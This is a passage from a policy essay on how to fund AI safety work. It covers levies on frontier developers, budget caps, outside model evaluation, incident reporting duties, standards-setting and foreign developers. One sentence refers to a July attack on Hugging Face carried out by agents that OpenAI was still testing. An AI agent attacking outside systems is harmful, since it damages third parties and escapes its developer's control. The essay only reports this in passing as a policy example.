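A body that is independent of the industry can also misuse its position by spending too much, continuing to operate after it has stopped being useful, or favouring some developers over others. Each of the usual safeguards addresses one of these problems.

Exemptions keep the levy from driving out small competitors. Exempt companies should still have their models tested, since a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model. The levy on larger developers would pay for those tests.

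A budget cap prevents the body from expanding at the developers' expense. *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* says that Ofcom's fees must meet but not exceed its costs. This rule stops Ofcom from making a profit, but if its costs double, so do the fees. A cap on the budget itself, such as $100 million adjusted for inflation, would force the body to justify any increase to the legislature.

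The opposite abuse is cutting the body's funding to punish it for publishing something embarrassing. The SEC's cuts to the audit overseer's budget in 2026 raised suspicions of this. A cap does not prevent such cuts, but approving budgets for three years at a time, with a minimum as well as a maximum, would make retaliation slower and more visible.

A review date keeps a levy from continuing only because no one has reconsidered it. Trout wants the insurance programme to expire or to hand more responsibility to private companies over time. But if a levy ends automatically unless the legislature renews it, developers can get rid of it by delaying the renewal. A better rule might let the levy continue for one more year at the old rate while legislators consider the review. The body that the levy funds shouldn't choose its own reviewers, which American farm promotion boards are allowed to do.

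Letting the payers vote protects them from spending they don't want, as the egg producers' referendum did. A vote suits optional services whose benefits go mainly to the industry, such as a larger emergency team. It is a poor way to decide whether evaluation should exist, since most of the benefit goes to people who don't have a vote.

The majority's power also needs limits. If the three developers had one vote each, the two largest could replace shares based on revenue with equal shares, saving themselves $29.8 million a year at the smallest firm's expense. Votes in proportion to payments would not prevent this, since the same two would hold 96% of them. The legislature should therefore fix the base of the levy and let the payers vote only on how much optional work to buy.

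A public majority on the board protects the remaining decisions, including which faults to investigate and when to publish. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations paper reports concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that move the board away from the public's priorities. Board members should therefore disclose their investments every year and wait a fixed period before working for a company they have overseen.

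## Judging three cases: evaluation, incident response and standards

Evaluation, incident response and standards each involve several jobs, and the best way to fund them differs by job. A single levy for "AI safety" would therefore charge developers for work that taxpayers should fund, and pool money for work that each developer should buy for itself.

| Work | Who should pay | Likely number of payers | Main cost of compulsion |
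|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one company's model | Its developer, by required purchase | About five | Later releases |
| Published test methods and secure test facilities | Frontier developers, by levy | About five | Excess burden, if the charge rises with sales |
| Standing emergency team | Frontier developers, by long contract, with a levy in reserve | About five | Paying staff who may have little to do |
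| Incident reports and warnings | Frontier developers, by levy, with a duty to report | About five | Companies may look less hard for incidents |
| Help for a victim | The victim, or the developer at fault | One or two per incident | A pooled fund would reward carelessness |
| Safety standards | Taxpayers | The whole public | The excess burden of taxation |

### Evaluation

A developer should have to buy tests of its own models, because outsiders get much of the benefit and the developer would otherwise buy too few. The rule would cover only a few companies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of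 frontier laboratories at roughly five.

The main voluntary alternative is the one-page White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to audits and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor or leave the Accord.

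Ball (2025) proposes giving developers a reason to stay in a voluntary scheme. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Olson thought voluntary organisations needed this kind of private benefit. However, the protection would prevent people harmed by misuse from suing the developer, a concession that isn't needed if the purchase is required.

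The main drawback of requiring tests is delay. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint that Khan examines, would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The deadline limits the delay, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer a slow, badly funded evaluator. Khan points out that the requirement would bind only as far as the evaluators could keep up.

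A law requiring companies to buy independent tests can work only if someone sells them. ARI thinks no healthy market in independent verification exists yet, so under its plan the government would do all the examining at first. As verifiers qualify in each area of risk, a developer would face two examinations, one by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. Later, two verifiers could do the work, with the government assigning one of them. A marked difference between the two reports would prompt a review, which would make a lenient verifier easier to spot.

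ARI would also pass verifiers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, and limit the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one developer. That limit can't be very low, because verifiers have so few customers. A verifier that earns the same amount from five developers gets 20% of its income from each.

A developer might object that the tests don't reliably measure danger. The Council on Foreign Relations paper accepts that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Companies could therefore pay for false reassurance. So the duty should begin with dangers that tests can already detect, and cover a company's continuing checks as well as a single result.

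The case for requiring outside tests would fail if, over several years, the tests rarely found a serious fault that the developer's own staff had missed. Even then, a legislature should check whether staff had become more careful because they expected outside testing.

If one public body does all the testing, its fees can also cover the cost of developing shared methods. But once private verifiers compete, those that pay to develop methods risk being undercut by those that don't, so the methods need pooled money. Pooling money can also avoid duplicating secure facilities. If a site for testing dangerous abilities costs $40 million a year and three verifiers each build one, they spend $120 million a year where a single shared site might be enough. User fees could cover the extra cost of each test, and a levy could keep the site open in years with little testing.

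Industries have sometimes paid for shared inspection without a law requiring it. Koivula and Tlaie trace the German inspection group TÜV to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But a brewer whose boiler exploded lost his own brewery, while an AI developer's worst accidents might mostly hurt other people.

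Developers already give some money voluntarily. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. With support from Microsoft and others, the project's total passed £27 million. A stronger voluntary arrangement would follow the Council on Foreign Relations paper and combine several years of funding and model access in one agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. If every large developer signed such an agreement, and renewed it after an unfavourable report on its own model, there would be little reason for a levy.

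### What a national institute would cost developers

Britain's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound.

Anthropic has published recent revenue figures to compare this with, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports them from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), the updated prospectus of 2 November. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) adds the comparison with early 2025 needed for the middle row of the table.

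| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $88 million as a share of it | Anthropic's rate if it paid a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 1.9% | 0.64% |
| 12 months to September 2026 (partly unaudited) | About $35.3 billion | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four (unaudited) | About $68 billion | 0.13% | 0.04% |

The 2026 figures in the table are unaudited, as interim results normally are, and the last row assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter level. Even so, one developer could pay for the whole institute with a small fraction of its current revenue.

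Besides the £66 million, the institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. If paying for computing doubled the budget of an American equivalent, the percentages would also double, but they would still be low at current revenue.

With a levy this small, some terms of the cost-benefit test are small too. Collection is cheap when there are only a few bills to send. At a rate of 0.13%, the part of the excess burden that depends on the levy's rate is only about $0.1 million if a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 2%.

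The part that depends on profit margins is larger. At the earlier margin of $30 per $100 in sales, it adds about $53 million, unless the levy is a fixed annual fee.

The calculation doesn't show how much more the service would be worth under a levy than under the best voluntary arrangement. With the $53 million burden, a levy that replaced no existing funding would have to add about $141 million in benefits a year, equivalent to saving about 14 lives at $10 million each. Developers' revenue can't show whether an institute would save that many. A copy of the British institute would also add less than the original did, because developers everywhere can already read the original's methods.

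Delay might cost more than the levy. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $68 billion by 10%. If a review holds the model back for 30 days, the longest period Hassabis suggests, the developer postpones about $560 million in sales, more than six times the institute's budget. Society loses less than that, because customers keep their money and can still use older models. But a legislature should worry more about how quickly the evaluator works than about whether developers can afford the levy.

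### Taxpayers or developers

Being able to pay doesn't mean a developer should. The public is the main beneficiary when a disaster is prevented, and $88 million is only about 26 cents per American. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to fund the government's testing office from the federal budget. OpenAI would save money if Congress agreed, but that doesn't make the argument for public funding wrong.

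The argument for charging developers is that they create some of the danger. But they might pass the charge on to customers, and it would then work like a tax on AI users, some of whom add very little to the danger.

One way to divide the bill is to ask which work would still be necessary if a particular developer closed. Nobody would need to test that developer's new models or review its incident reports, so the developer should pay for both. Hospitals and power companies would still need protection from attackers using other models, and taxpayers should pay for that. Research into testing methods can be funded both ways, with a levy on developers for methods designed for their own models and taxes for basic research that would be useful whoever built the models.

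General taxes also impose an excess burden, so the burden of a levy isn't a decisive reason to use general taxes instead. Tax funding can also disappear quickly, as MS-ISAC's members found in 2025. ARI wants "dedicated funding" for government examiners but doesn't name a source.

Public money and developer fees can also be used in sequence. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a proposed California initiative to create an AI safety commission, which regulated companies would pay for. If registration fees weren't enough to set it up, the state could advance up to $10 million, which the commission would repay with interest. A new body has to hire testers before it can send its first bills, so public money at the start makes sense even when developers will eventually pay.

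### Incident response

An emergency team has to exist before anyone knows who will need it, which makes an advance agreement attractive. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and each of five developers has a 10% chance of needing it in a given year. If help in an emergency would be worth $30 million, access is worth $3 million a year to each developer, which is more than the $2 million cost of an equal share.

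The agreement could still collapse. If one company's safeguards improve and its chance of needing help falls to 5%, access is worth only $1.5 million to it, so it leaves. The other four then pay $2.5 million each, which is still worthwhile. If a second company leaves, the remaining three must each pay $3.33 million, more than the $3 million each expects to gain. A contract of about five years would prevent companies from leaving as soon as their risk fell.

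If an attack was spreading to hospitals from a company that hadn't signed, the team would probably help that company, even though it could in theory refuse. Companies that expected this would have less reason to sign, so there should be a levy in reserve that takes effect if a large developer stays out. The levy would be hard to defend if serious incidents were so rare that the team was usually idle, or if developers kept renewing the contract voluntarily.

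Warnings cost much less to send, but they depend on information that companies may prefer to keep private. If one of five developers withholds its $2 million contribution, the other four can make up the money, but they may have no way to replace information about an incident it conceals. A duty to report therefore matters more than a levy for warnings.

For example, suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business but save other firms $200 million. The company has a reason to keep quiet, even if it has paid its levy in full. If concealment has a 20% chance of discovery, the fine must exceed $250 million to outweigh the $50 million saved. If the chance is 50%, the fine only has to exceed $100 million. Protection for whistleblowers, which ARI and OpenAI both propose, could help raise the chance of discovery.

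The law has to define what companies must report. Khan notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A broad definition could overwhelm the office with trivial reports, while a narrow one could miss an early sign of trouble.

OpenAI's proposed duty covers incidents involving "deployed models", so it might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. ARI's definition of deployment, which includes a developer's internal use, seems better because a model can do damage before customers have access to it.

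A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. This is the most serious objection to the duty to report, because the duty could leave everyone knowing less than before. The law should therefore also require monitoring, and should not punish a company merely for reporting the truth. ARI wants developers to report quarterly on how far AI is automating their research, and would give those reports this protection. The same principle could apply to incident reports.

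Voluntary sharing would be easier if developers knew what competition law allowed. OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that companies can share information on threats and lessons from incidents. That would help developers warn one another, but not the thousands of firms that use their models. If developers began reporting serious incidents promptly and publicly without a law, and outside investigators found few unreported ones, a legal duty to report them would add little.

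Under New York's RAISE Act, developers report incidents and pay for the office that reviews them. Federal policy is less settled. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that a government task force will develop ways for laboratories to notify officials of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. The task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require such notices, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

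Helping a particular victim usually doesn't require a shared fund. The victim can buy insurance or pay an emergency firm, and a developer whose model caused the damage can reimburse the cost. A fund that paid for everyone would give companies less reason to protect themselves. The main objection is that a small hospital may be unable to pay during an attack. Public money could cover the first few days, and the government could recover it later from whoever was responsible. A shared fund would become worthwhile if attacks often spread because victims couldn't afford help.

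### Standards

Developers will volunteer to help write standards because the standards affect their costs and their competitors. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue for rapidly evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Their interest in the rules suggests that the problem isn't a lack of industry effort, though it doesn't prove that they would write weak rules.

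Suppose a draft standard would require a test that costs each of five developers $20 million a year and prevents $300 million of harm to the public. The test is worth three times its total cost, but each developer has $20 million at stake and will gladly pay an engineer to argue against it. The benefit to the public is less than a dollar per person, so few people will pay to argue for it. Voluntary funding may therefore produce a standard quickly but leave out a worthwhile test.

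This is a reason to spend public money on independent experts. Twenty of them at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or about two cents per American. A levy could raise the same sum, but if it were a fixed percentage of sales, a strict standard that reduced sales would also reduce the standard-setters' budget. A levy would also be more open to a First Amendment challenge. Developers could instead pay for shared testing tools, as the Council on Foreign Relations paper suggests. They may do that voluntarily, since they would all benefit from tools that produce comparable results.

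Independent experts may lack the knowledge to write a workable standard, so they will need evidence from developers. Under ARI's plan, if one company shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible, the regulator could later require it of everyone. A company would therefore benefit from demonstrating a safeguard that is expensive for its rivals, but it might avoid demonstrating one that is expensive for itself.

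ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies shouldn't set their standards alone, because each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for regulation, so its judgement needs checking against the commitments themselves. A useful experiment would be to give an industry committee and an independent panel the same question and compare their drafts. If the industry's drafts were regularly as strict as the panel's, volunteers could do most of the drafting. If independent experts wouldn't serve even when paid, a legislature would have to rely more on the industry and concentrate on reviewing its drafts.

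### Developers in other countries

A national levy can leave out companies that create much of the danger. Foreign developers can read published test methods without paying, and people in the country that charges the levy may still use those developers' models. The American standards body Hassabis proposes would test frontier models from any country, whether or not the public can download them. The law can require foreign developers to undergo testing and pay as a condition of selling in the United States.

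The rule is much harder to enforce for a model that anyone can download free from a foreign website. The developer may have no American revenue and no office to bill. OpenAI proposes to stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. That puts pressure on developers through their customers, but it doesn't affect a private company that runs the model on its own computers. A government could also charge cloud companies that sell access to such models, since those companies have customers and property in its jurisdiction.

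Domestic developers can move as well. The Legislative Analyst's Office warns that companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the California initiative. The initiative applies to companies that do substantial AI research in the state, and charges them up to 0.5% of their California revenue or, in some cases, an amount based on their research spending there. A company could move its researchers to another state, avoid the charge, and still sell to Californians. A rule that covered everyone selling frontier models in California would be harder to avoid, because customers are less likely to move than laboratories.

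At 0.13% of revenue, or 13 cents per $100 of sales, the levy itself is unlikely to drive many companies away. Slow or duplicated testing would give them a stronger reason to leave. Governments could avoid much of the duplication by accepting one another's results, but the Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be wary of an industry-funded American body. It recommends reserving seats for allied governments from the start.

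Even a well-designed national levy doesn't stop governments from free riding on one another, and no authority can make them all contribute. A government with a large AI industry may find it worthwhile to pay anyway, as Firm A did in the testing laboratory. If the most dangerous models came from developers with no sales in the country, domestic companies would be paying a levy for dangers they hadn't created. In that case, taxpayers should fund the defence, and the government would do better to seek an agreement with the countries where those developers work than to raise the levy at home.
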